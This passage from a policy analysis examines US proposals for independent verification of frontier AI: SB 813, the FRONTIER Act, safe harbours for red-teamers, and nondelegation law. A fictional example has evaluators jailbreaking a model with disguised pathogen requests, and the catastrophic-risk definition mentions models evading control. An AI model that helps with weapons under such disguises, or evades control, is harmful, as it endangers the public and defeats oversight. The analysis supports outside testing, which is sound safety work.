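McNerney argued that independent experts could adapt their standards as the technology changed, without burdening developers with red tape. Academics who supported the bill added that the experts would remain accountable to government leaders. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, argued in January 2026 that the framework combined safety standards, business incentives and lower legal risk. Fathom may have had its own interest in the bill, because it had told legislators in 2025 that it was one of the few bodies capable of becoming an MRO.

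None of these arguments resolves the Consumer Attorneys' objection about people injured under poor standards. A flexible standard can still be a bad one, and making a certifier accountable to the attorney general does not compensate the injured person. Supporters responded more effectively by giving up the shield. The enacted clause is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do anyway, and the group was no longer on the list of registered opponents in July 2026.

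### Do volunteers need protection?

The strongest evidence that developers will volunteer without legal protection is that some already have. OpenAI and Anthropic let METR and others examine their models with no promise that it would help them in court, and both companies endorsed SB 813 after the bill had lost its strong protection. Software companies routinely pay accountants for SOC 2 reports on their security controls because business customers ask for them. In 2025, the Judiciary Committee similarly suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward.

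Fathom itself likened IVOs to schemes such as LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. Tens of thousands of buildings have earned LEED certification, even though it gives their owners no general immunity from lawsuits. Tenants liked it, and some governments offered tax breaks for it or required it for public buildings.

But developers chose most of the evaluators they have let in and negotiated the terms. A company that welcomes METR might still refuse a public certification that it could fail. OpenAI and Anthropic also have reputations for safety to protect, whereas a less prominent developer may see only the cost and the risk of a damaging report. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to treat certification under the original SB 813 as a strategic asset and include it in their legal defence planning, so at least some lawyers expected the shield to appeal to clients.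 In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation also welcomed limited protection as a way to encourage safer practices.

Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies sued over a data breach an affirmative defence to claims that they failed to take reasonable security measures. To use the defence, a company must have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The company does not need an outside certificate, and it has a year to adapt when the framework changes.

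Ohio's defence is weaker than SB 813's original one because the company has to prove that it followed its security programme. A hospital that wrote an excellent security policy but ignored it would lose its protection. The hospital also cannot count on ending the case early, since the parties may spend months arguing over whether its programme met the law's requirements.

The effect of Ohio's law on security is hard to measure. Few, if any, reported court decisions have depended on the defence, and companies had other reasons to follow the same frameworks, such as the expectations of insurers and large customers. Several states have passed similar laws, but that does not show that companies responded to them. Connecticut's narrower 2021 version protects a qualifying company only from punitive damages, so the company must still compensate the people it harmed. A similar limit for AI would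 give developers some reward without reducing compensation for the people they harm.

A federal scheme for anti-terrorism products is better evidence that strong protection attracts applicants. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can cap what the seller of an approved product owes after a terrorist attack. A seller that earns a further certification gets a legal presumption that defeats most claims, unless the seller deliberately misled the department. The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security.

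The scheme has barely been tested in court. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the casino company MGM Resorts sued more than 1,000 victims, seeking a ruling that the SAFETY Act blocked their claims because MGM's security contractor held a certification. MGM agreed in 2019 to pay up to $800 million to settle, before any court had decided whether the act applied. A company may therefore pay for protection for years and learn its limits only after a disaster.

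This evidence suggests that the leading developers do not need a liability shield to accept some outside testing. Developers with less to gain from a good reputation might need one, but protecting them would also be riskier. Illinois requires outside audits, so it does not need to offer developers a shield in return for accepting them.

### Protection for people who test models

Researchers who test models need a different kind of safe harbour, one that protects them from the developers. METR has permission to test Anthropic's models, but a graduate student who tries to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a chatbot usually does not, and to the company she looks much like a criminal. She may lose her account, and she risks a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service or, in some circumstances, laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections.

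In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who tested its systems in good faith and followed established rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect these testers from having their accounts suspended. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

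Account suspensions are the harder problem, because the systems that catch criminals also catch researchers who use the same prompts, and a company cannot exempt anyone who claims to be doing research. The proposal was to let an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers in advance, or to give suspended researchers an independent appeal. Several companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but they chose the participants themselves, so a critic could reasonably fear rejection.

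A legal promise from a company is useful even if the company can later withdraw it, because American anti-hacking law depends largely on whether someone had permission to use a computer system. A student who relied on a written promise would have a good argument that she had permission when she ran her tests.

Protection has grown since then, mostly through voluntary promises. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet conditions such as respecting user data and reporting flaws responsibly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research, which companies can adopt.

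American law has changed less. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking statute. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers tests for racial bias or dangerous chemistry advice, which may have nothing to do with computer security. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on bypassing copyright protections. The Copyright Office had advised that researchers' difficulties came largely from the platforms' control over access rather than from the ban.

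The new state laws do little for these outsiders. SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, regulate people who audit on behalf of someone else, so they don't protect a student who tests a chatbot independently. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that evaluators reviewing a developer's risk report should be free to publish almost anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about how the developer treated them. If Congress or a state adopted that rule, it would help evaluators like METR, but not people who test a model without the developer's invitation.

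Official evaluators can also face lawsuits from people who relied on their work. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped while wearing new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal of approval. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for carelessly endorsing them. SB 813 gives IVOs no immunity from such a claim. Alder would run little risk by giving Corvid a confidential report, because no customer would read it. But if Alder publicly certified that Corvid's chatbot was safe for teenagers, it could be sued along with Corvid. That risk gives Alder a reason to test carefully but also to certify as little as possible.

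## What would a federal authorising statute add?

Independent verification is voluntary for developers in California and Connecticut. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The bill offers developers no immunity or legal presumption in return, since they would have to take part anyway.

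The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. They split it up because a single bill could have gone to eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan argued that the threats from AI were "growing by the day" but that Congress could meet them without smothering innovation (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Obernolte wants to protect Americans from catastrophe and give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

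Under the June draft, the director of CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would have licensed the IVOs. The IVOs would have checked both whether developers obeyed the law and whether their safety measures were adequate, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill splits that work between two outside checks and makes a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, responsible for licensing.

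### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sorts them into tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including their affiliates'. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Duties added |
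|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Under Secretary; report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use of models |
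| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

A company must exceed both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use and sold almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier and face no outside audit. That is a serious gap if Leicht is right to worry most about developers that expect their next system to transform the world.

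The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring that company under the law.

The framework, the audit and the IVO's work all concern catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot that encourages self-harm would not meet this definition, but Connecticut's pilot could cover it.

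### Passing the audit and failing the assessment

The annual audit checks whether a developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The IVO checks whether the framework itself is good enough, and also checks the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards.

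Suppose Corvid, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, has grown into the top tier. Its framework requires two biologists to spend a week asking each new model for help with making a pathogen. Corvid may release the model if it helps in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The biologists run the test, the model helps in 2 per cent of attempts, and Corvid releases it. The auditor reads the records and finds that Corvid followed its framework.

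The IVO's testers then disguise the same requests with tricks that anyone can find online, and the model helps in 40 per cent of attempts. Corvid therefore fails its assessment even though it passed its audit. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might rule out a test as weak as Corvid's, but it will be hard to keep general rules up to date with new tricks.

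The IVO sends its report to Corvid and the Under Secretary at the same time. Corvid has 14 days to describe what it will do about the problem, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Corvid must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. But under California's AB 1405, Corvid could withhold a bad audit.

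Corvid would face a fine of up to $1 million a day for withholding records from the IVO or failing to respond to its report. The bill does not expressly require Corvid to fix the weakness, but the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might create that duty. If the IVO believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce, who would have emergency powers to restrict the model.

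Much of the statute's value would come from powers the government could use after publishing a bad report but before declaring an emergency. Fathom (2026) strongly supports the bill and asked for one priority change, which would give the government more ways to push companies to close gaps early.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Unlike SB 813, the FRONTIER Act sets the kind of outcome that Hadfield and Clark want governments to set. A developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Fathom praises this as a single public standard for both developers and IVOs.

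The standard leaves a great deal to whoever estimates the numbers, because nobody can yet measure the probability of a catastrophe well enough to tell 1 per cent from 3. Suppose Corvid's model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the IVO puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, which makes the expected harm $100 billion, but fails at 3 per cent, which makes it $300 billion.

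The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. Corvid and its customers would receive most of the benefits, while many of the people at risk might never have used the model. Congress would have decided that benefits can justify some risk of catastrophe, which would give the standard a democratic basis that an industry threshold lacks. But the IVOs would still decide how much risk the benefits justify, unless the Under Secretary's rules were much more precise than the bill.

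### Getting and losing a federal licence

If Alder, the small evaluator in the same example, wanted a federal licence, it would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would describe Alder's tests and methods, how it would recommend corrections and check that developers made them, how it would keep up with new models, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that Alder was independent of the AI industry, taking advice from expert panels where needed.

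The detailed conflict-of-interest rules would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. They must make IVOs report where their money comes from and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. Corvid would choose its own IVO, and the bill leaves IVO fees to the Under Secretary's rules, although it forbids developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke Alder's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Alder would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that Corvid failed to carry out. This exception would give Alder a strong reason to put every serious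 weakness in writing.

Alder's clients would have no legal protection to lose, unlike clients in Ball's scheme. They would only need to find another IVO, so they would have less reason to avoid a lenient one.

The bill limits IVOs' liability. If a model that Alder had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue Alder only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A business that lost its property could not sue Alder at all, even if Alder had lied. The immunity has a practical purpose, since a small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But it removes much of the legal pressure on an IVO to be careful, so most of the incentive has to come from the threat of losing its licence.

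### Would enough evaluators qualify?

That threat is credible only if other IVOs can take over. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The independence test could leave even fewer candidates, since METR relies on free access to developers' models and Accenture has business ties to Anthropic.

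The bill's timetable allows for a shortage of IVOs. The largest developers would have at least a year to hire one after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO able to take a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty to hire would never begin. Licensed IVOs could hire specialists for parts of an assessment, so a biosafety group could contribute without running all of it. The market would still be small, because the top tier would probably contain only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

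The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on this market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new entrants and threats to IVOs' independence, and recommend changes. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so very few IVOs might be licensed by then.

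Someone also has to run the licensing. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for creating the position of Under Secretary in a one-sentence definition and then giving the holder a long list of duties. The bill authorises no money for the licensing, and the fees it collects from large developers cover only the cost of registering them. The June draft would at least have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop.

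King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, nevertheless calls it the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing frontier risks in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. He likes that it licenses IVOs instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This is an advantage when methods change so quickly, but it makes a well-staffed office more important, because officials would have to judge each IVO's methods themselves.

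### Which state laws would the bill displace?

The July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois' audits, the first any state has required, are due to begin in 2028. The bill would also block the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts.

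States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

The word "new" could be disputed in court. California might argue that SB 53 imposes nothing new, because developers already have to obey it. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but judges give more weight to a law's text than to a summary.

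California's schemes for evaluators would probably survive in a reduced form. The bill protects only developers from state obligations, whereas SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors. Connecticut's pilot should also survive because it is voluntary. But AB 1405 covers only audits of compliance with state law, and if SB 53 no longer applied, there would be much less state law to audit frontier developers against.

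The federal bill would create more work for evaluators than these voluntary schemes, because it would require the largest developers to hire one. But states would lose the power to demand more from developers if the federal scheme proved weak.

The June draft would have displaced a wider range of state laws than the July bill, but for only three years unless Congress renewed it. The July bill has no end date. At a panel on December 1, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected even to the shorter period. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

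At the same event, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a consistent national standard, partly because conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. That concern is reasonable for AI laws in general but barely applies here, because few small businesses train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### OpenAI's blueprint and government review

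OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before the June draft, calls for annual independent audits of large developers and periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. It also calls for a federal law that would displace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI therefore backed the main elements of the FRONTIER Act before the bill existed, though that does not amount to endorsing its text. OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, and the bill gives developers none.

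Unlike the bill, OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and a developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The blueprint would also let CAISI give grants to new assessment organisations, which would address the shortage of evaluators more directly than an annual GAO report.

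OpenAI has an interest in how a federal law is written. The journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that OpenAI and Anthropic helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws, so they would find a federal law based on those laws easier to accept. A single federal law would also spare OpenAI from stricter rules in other states. However, the proposal for government testing goes beyond what New York and Illinois require.

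The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on November 10 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the most powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, unless the agency missed its deadline.

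The NSA could test a model against classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which METR cannot do. But a review before release may come too late, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would assess internal use as well as public releases, and would continue monitoring between releases. Congress could sensibly adopt both, with the NSA testing models for weapons risks and IVOs examining how the company manages its models day to day.

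Other proposals give private evaluators a less central place. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license the developers themselves through federal charters that they must renew every ten years.

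### After the November election

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass in its July form. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December, as Saxena reported. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

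Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the next Congress, Trahan will be in the House majority and Obernolte in the minority.

On November 19, Trahan outlined a revised bill that would meet several of the objections to the original. It would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom had requested. It would also extend independent verification to more developers or activities and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

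The revision would also make the federal law a floor, so more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Judges or officials would then have to decide which laws are more protective, which will not always be clear. Massachusetts might require an evaluation of each model every four months, while the federal law required continuous monitoring of the whole company and a report every six months. A developer could argue that the federal law was already stricter, and Massachusetts could disagree.

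A federal floor would please states that want to go further, but it would remove much of what the industry hoped to gain from a federal law. Democrats will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. They also lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump, whose White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

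## How much public power may a legislature give to a private body?

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a developer that failed its assessment might argue in court that Congress had given government power to a private company. Judges would test that argument against the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets the government use private helpers only if they work under a federal agency with authority over them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). In practice, the agency must keep the final power to approve, reject or change what the private body does, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

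The doctrine rests partly on the separation of powers, because the Constitution gives federal power to Congress, the president and the courts, and they may not pass it on to outsiders. It also rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. A company whose rivals write the rules it must follow can reasonably complain that the process is unfair.

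### From coal mines to telephone bills

A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of America's coal and the representatives of most miners agree on maximum working hours that would also bind smaller producers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let private businesses make rules for competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. A law that let OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set testing requirements for every smaller developer would have the same defect.

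Congress then rewrote the law. Regional boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission decided whether to approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

The latest major case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned the fees that telecoms companies pay to make phone and internet services more widely available. A private nonprofit estimates the programme's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set the fees. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. They lost six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The majority thought it was enough that the private recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of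 how freely given".

That rule is generous to private evaluators because it depends on who has the power to decide, and hardly at all on how carefully that official uses it. An overworked Under Secretary who accepted every IVO's recommendation would probably satisfy it, as long as nothing took effect without her approval.

### Can a private body punish a horse trainer?

In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of developing national doping and safety rules for thoroughbred racing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the scheme in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not review the Authority's policy choices. Within weeks, Congress amended the law to let the FTC cancel, change or add to the Authority's rules. As the Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the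 Appointments Clause* points out, the rules still stay in force until the FTC does so.

The courts now disagree mainly about enforcement. The Authority can investigate a trainer for doping a horse, fine him, and ask a federal court to make him obey the rules, all without the FTC's permission. He can appeal to an administrative law judge and then ask the FTC for review, but the penalty takes effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

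The Fifth Circuit ruled on June 11, 2026, that this review comes too late to put the FTC in charge. A trainer facing a growing legal bill might also settle before the FTC looked at his case. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio, had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025, relying partly on the FTC's power to write a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before bringing a case.

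The two rulings conflict slightly less than they seem to. In the Sixth Circuit, Oklahoma and the other challengers attacked the law as a whole, so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. A trainer there might still succeed in challenging a particular penalty. But the Fifth Circuit's reasoning is more worrying for anyone designing an AI regulator, because an agency's unused power to supervise was not enough to make the scheme constitutional.

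The law remained in effect in June 2026, though an injunction blocked its enforcement in Louisiana, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. Parties from both cases have asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement. The federal government defends the Authority, which the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) describes as proposing rules and helping the FTC enforce the statute. The requests were still pending in September, when Supreme Court Report, a statistical forecasting website for the court's docket, gave the government's petition a 62 per cent chance of a hearing, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical paid petition.

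### FINRA and the brokerage that faced expulsion

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms, nearly all of which must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) describes self-regulation in the securities industry as a "centuries-old tradition".

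One of FINRA's members, Alpine Securities, sued when FINRA tried to expel it. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that expulsion would have forced Alpine to close its securities business, and that winning at the SEC months later could not have brought the business back. The court did not block FINRA's other penalties. Its ruling was preliminary, so the court decided only that Alpine would probably win on this point. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

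One of the three judges would have gone further, objecting that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, its prosecutions or its first decisions in a case. The Fifth Circuit made a similar objection about horse racing. But the majority's ruling left FINRA with "business as usual" in nearly all respects, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*.

For AI, Alpine's case matters most to small developers. A company with one product might not survive an order to withdraw it, even if an official reversed the order six months later. A statute that let an IVO issue such an order should therefore require an official to review it first.

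### Three jobs for an IVO

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any private AI regulator. The table applies them to an IVO that assesses Corvid, the fictional developer, under a federal law.

| | The IVO only reports | The IVO certifies, with effect in court | The IVO writes binding standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Congress or an agency | Often the IVO | The IVO |
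| Who can overrule the IVO? | The agency, which need not accept the report | A judge, if the certificate creates only a presumption; nobody, if it gives immunity | Nobody, unless an agency must approve each standard |
| Who enforces? | The agency | The courts, when someone sues | The IVO or the agency |
| What appeal exists? | Corvid can contest the agency's decision | An injured person can rebut a presumption but not an immunity | Whatever the statute provides, ideally before a penalty takes effect |
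| Risk that a court strikes it down | Low | Low for a presumption, higher for immunity | High without agency approval |

An IVO that only reports is the safest design. Its report might drive customers away from Corvid, but so might a bad newspaper review, and neither is an exercise of government power. The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this design. It would force the largest developers to hire an IVO, but Congress itself would impose that duty. A dispute could arise if Corvid refused to give an IVO records it thought irrelevant. Officials or judges, not the IVO, should then decide whether Corvid has to pay a fine.

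A certificate with effect in court is riskier because it can take legal claims away from people who had no part in the assessment. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given near-immunity for certified models and left injured people no way to contest the certificate itself. Legislatures can abolish a type of lawsuit themselves, but this bill would have let a private company, paid by Corvid, decide which victims lost their claims. No court has ruled on such a scheme, but the victims' lawyer would have a plausible due process argument. Letting a judge set aside a carelessly issued certificate would remove most of the problem.

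Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators, which could impose requirements and collect fines, come closest to an IVO that writes binding standards. The Fifth Circuit might well find the government's power to revoke their licences too indirect a form of control, since an official could revoke a regulator's licence but not reverse a particular fine. It would be legally safer for an agency to approve each regulator's requirements and review fines before anyone had to pay. But this would be slower, which would defeat part of the purpose of using private regulators.

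Ball's certifiers also write standards, but these bind only developers that volunteer. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes an earlier Sixth Circuit ruling that condemns schemes in which a private body "creates the law". That description is hard to apply to a standard that companies may ignore.

### Who may sit on the supervising agency?

A private body needs a public supervisor, and the Constitution limits who that can be. People who hold a continuing federal post and exercise significant legal authority are "officers of the United States". The president normally appoints them with the Senate's consent, though Congress can give the power to appoint junior officers to the president alone, a court or the head of a department. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that congressional leaders could not appoint members of the Federal Election Commission, which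 enforces campaign finance law.

Ball's federal commission would have this problem because Congress would fill some of its seats, and licensing certifiers is the sort of power that only officers may exercise. The president could appoint all the members instead, but that would weaken Ball's attempt to keep the commission out of politics.

The Cato Institute argues that the horseracing Authority's directors are officers too, because they issue binding federal rules, and that nobody appointed them properly. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument, reasoning that the Authority is private. If the Supreme Court accepted the argument, a private body that wrote binding AI rules would need government-appointed directors. An IVO that only reported its findings would face little risk from such a ruling, since it would not exercise legal authority over anyone.

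Even a properly appointed commission would have less independence than Ball might hope for. According to the law firm MoloLamken, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026) ended Congress's power to insulate agencies such as the FTC from presidential control, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. The ruling changes little for the FRONTIER Act, whose Under Secretary would work inside the Commerce Department, but it means that people the president can dismiss now have the final say over FINRA and the horseracing Authority. Voters can more easily tell whom to blame for bad supervision, but they have less protection against a president who wants an evaluator to go easy on a favoured company.

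*Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality of Executive Agencies* (Somin 2026) raises the more drastic possibility that agencies Congress meant to be independent are no longer lawful at all. If a court ruled that way, a private regulator could lose the public supervisor that makes its role constitutional.

### What limits apply to the states?

Each state has its own rules on delegation, because the federal separation of powers does not restrict how a state such as California or Texas arranges its government. But the Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give people due process, and the Supreme Court has used it to stop private people from wielding public power arbitrarily. In a 1928 case from Seattle, the Court rejected a zoning rule that required a home for elderly poor people to get its neighbours' consent.

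Texas is one of the stricter states. Its legislature let a foundation run by cotton growers destroy infested crops and charge other growers for a campaign against the boll weevil, an insect that eats cotton. The Texas Supreme Court struck this down in 1997. Under its test, courts consider, among other factors, whether the state can review what the private body does and whether that body has a financial interest in its decisions. An IVO with former Corvid employees on its board could face close scrutiny over its financial interests.

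California's courts are more permissive, and generally allow delegation if the legislature has made the basic policy choice and provided safeguards against abuse. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court let the city of Alhambra tie its firefighters' pay to wages in Los Angeles, reasoning that Los Angeles was unlikely to overpay its own firefighters. SB 813 should pass this test easily, because IVOs advise willing clients and a state agency decides who qualifies. A law that made every future edition of a private AI standard compulsory would be more doubtful, because legislators cannot make the basic policy choice for editions that have not yet been written.

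States also have to respect interstate commerce, so California can't favour its own companies over outsiders without a very good reason. It could not, for example, reserve IVO status for evaluators based in the state. But a state law can still be valid even if it changes how companies behave elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, California can probably demand an audit of a model sold to Californians but trained in Texas. It would have a weaker case for regulating a model that a Texas company used only in its own offices.

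### Can a state make a company describe its own risks?

The First Amendment limits state and federal laws that force companies to speak. Courts usually let a government require a seller to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, but they are more suspicious of laws that require the seller to give an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a California requirement for online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material was probably unconstitutional, even though the reports would have gone to the attorney general on request and not to the public.

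AI safety laws require companies to report both facts and opinions. A state could probably make Corvid publish the share of attempts in which its model helped testers with a dangerous pathogen. Corvid would have a stronger objection to publishing its opinion on whether the model's benefits justify the risk of a catastrophe. California could reasonably reply that a report on biological weapons has little to do with the lawful speech at issue in *NetChoice*, but a legislature is still safer requiring test results than a company's judgement of them.

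### The White House campaign against state AI laws

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also used federal grants, including leftover money from a broadband programme, to pressure states, and told the FCC and FTC to look for ways to displace state rules.

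Congress can override a state law, and so can an agency using power Congress gave it, but an executive order cannot. Without such action, the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The pork ruling has made the interstate commerce argument harder to win. Threats to withhold grants are also limited, because Congress controls federal spending and the president cannot freely add his own conditions.

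Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on them from a budget bill. Trump's order has not stopped states from legislating either. California enacted AB 1405 and SB 813 nine months after he signed it. In July 2026 the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were still asking Congress to displace the main state laws on frontier AI.

### Lawful delegation without public consent

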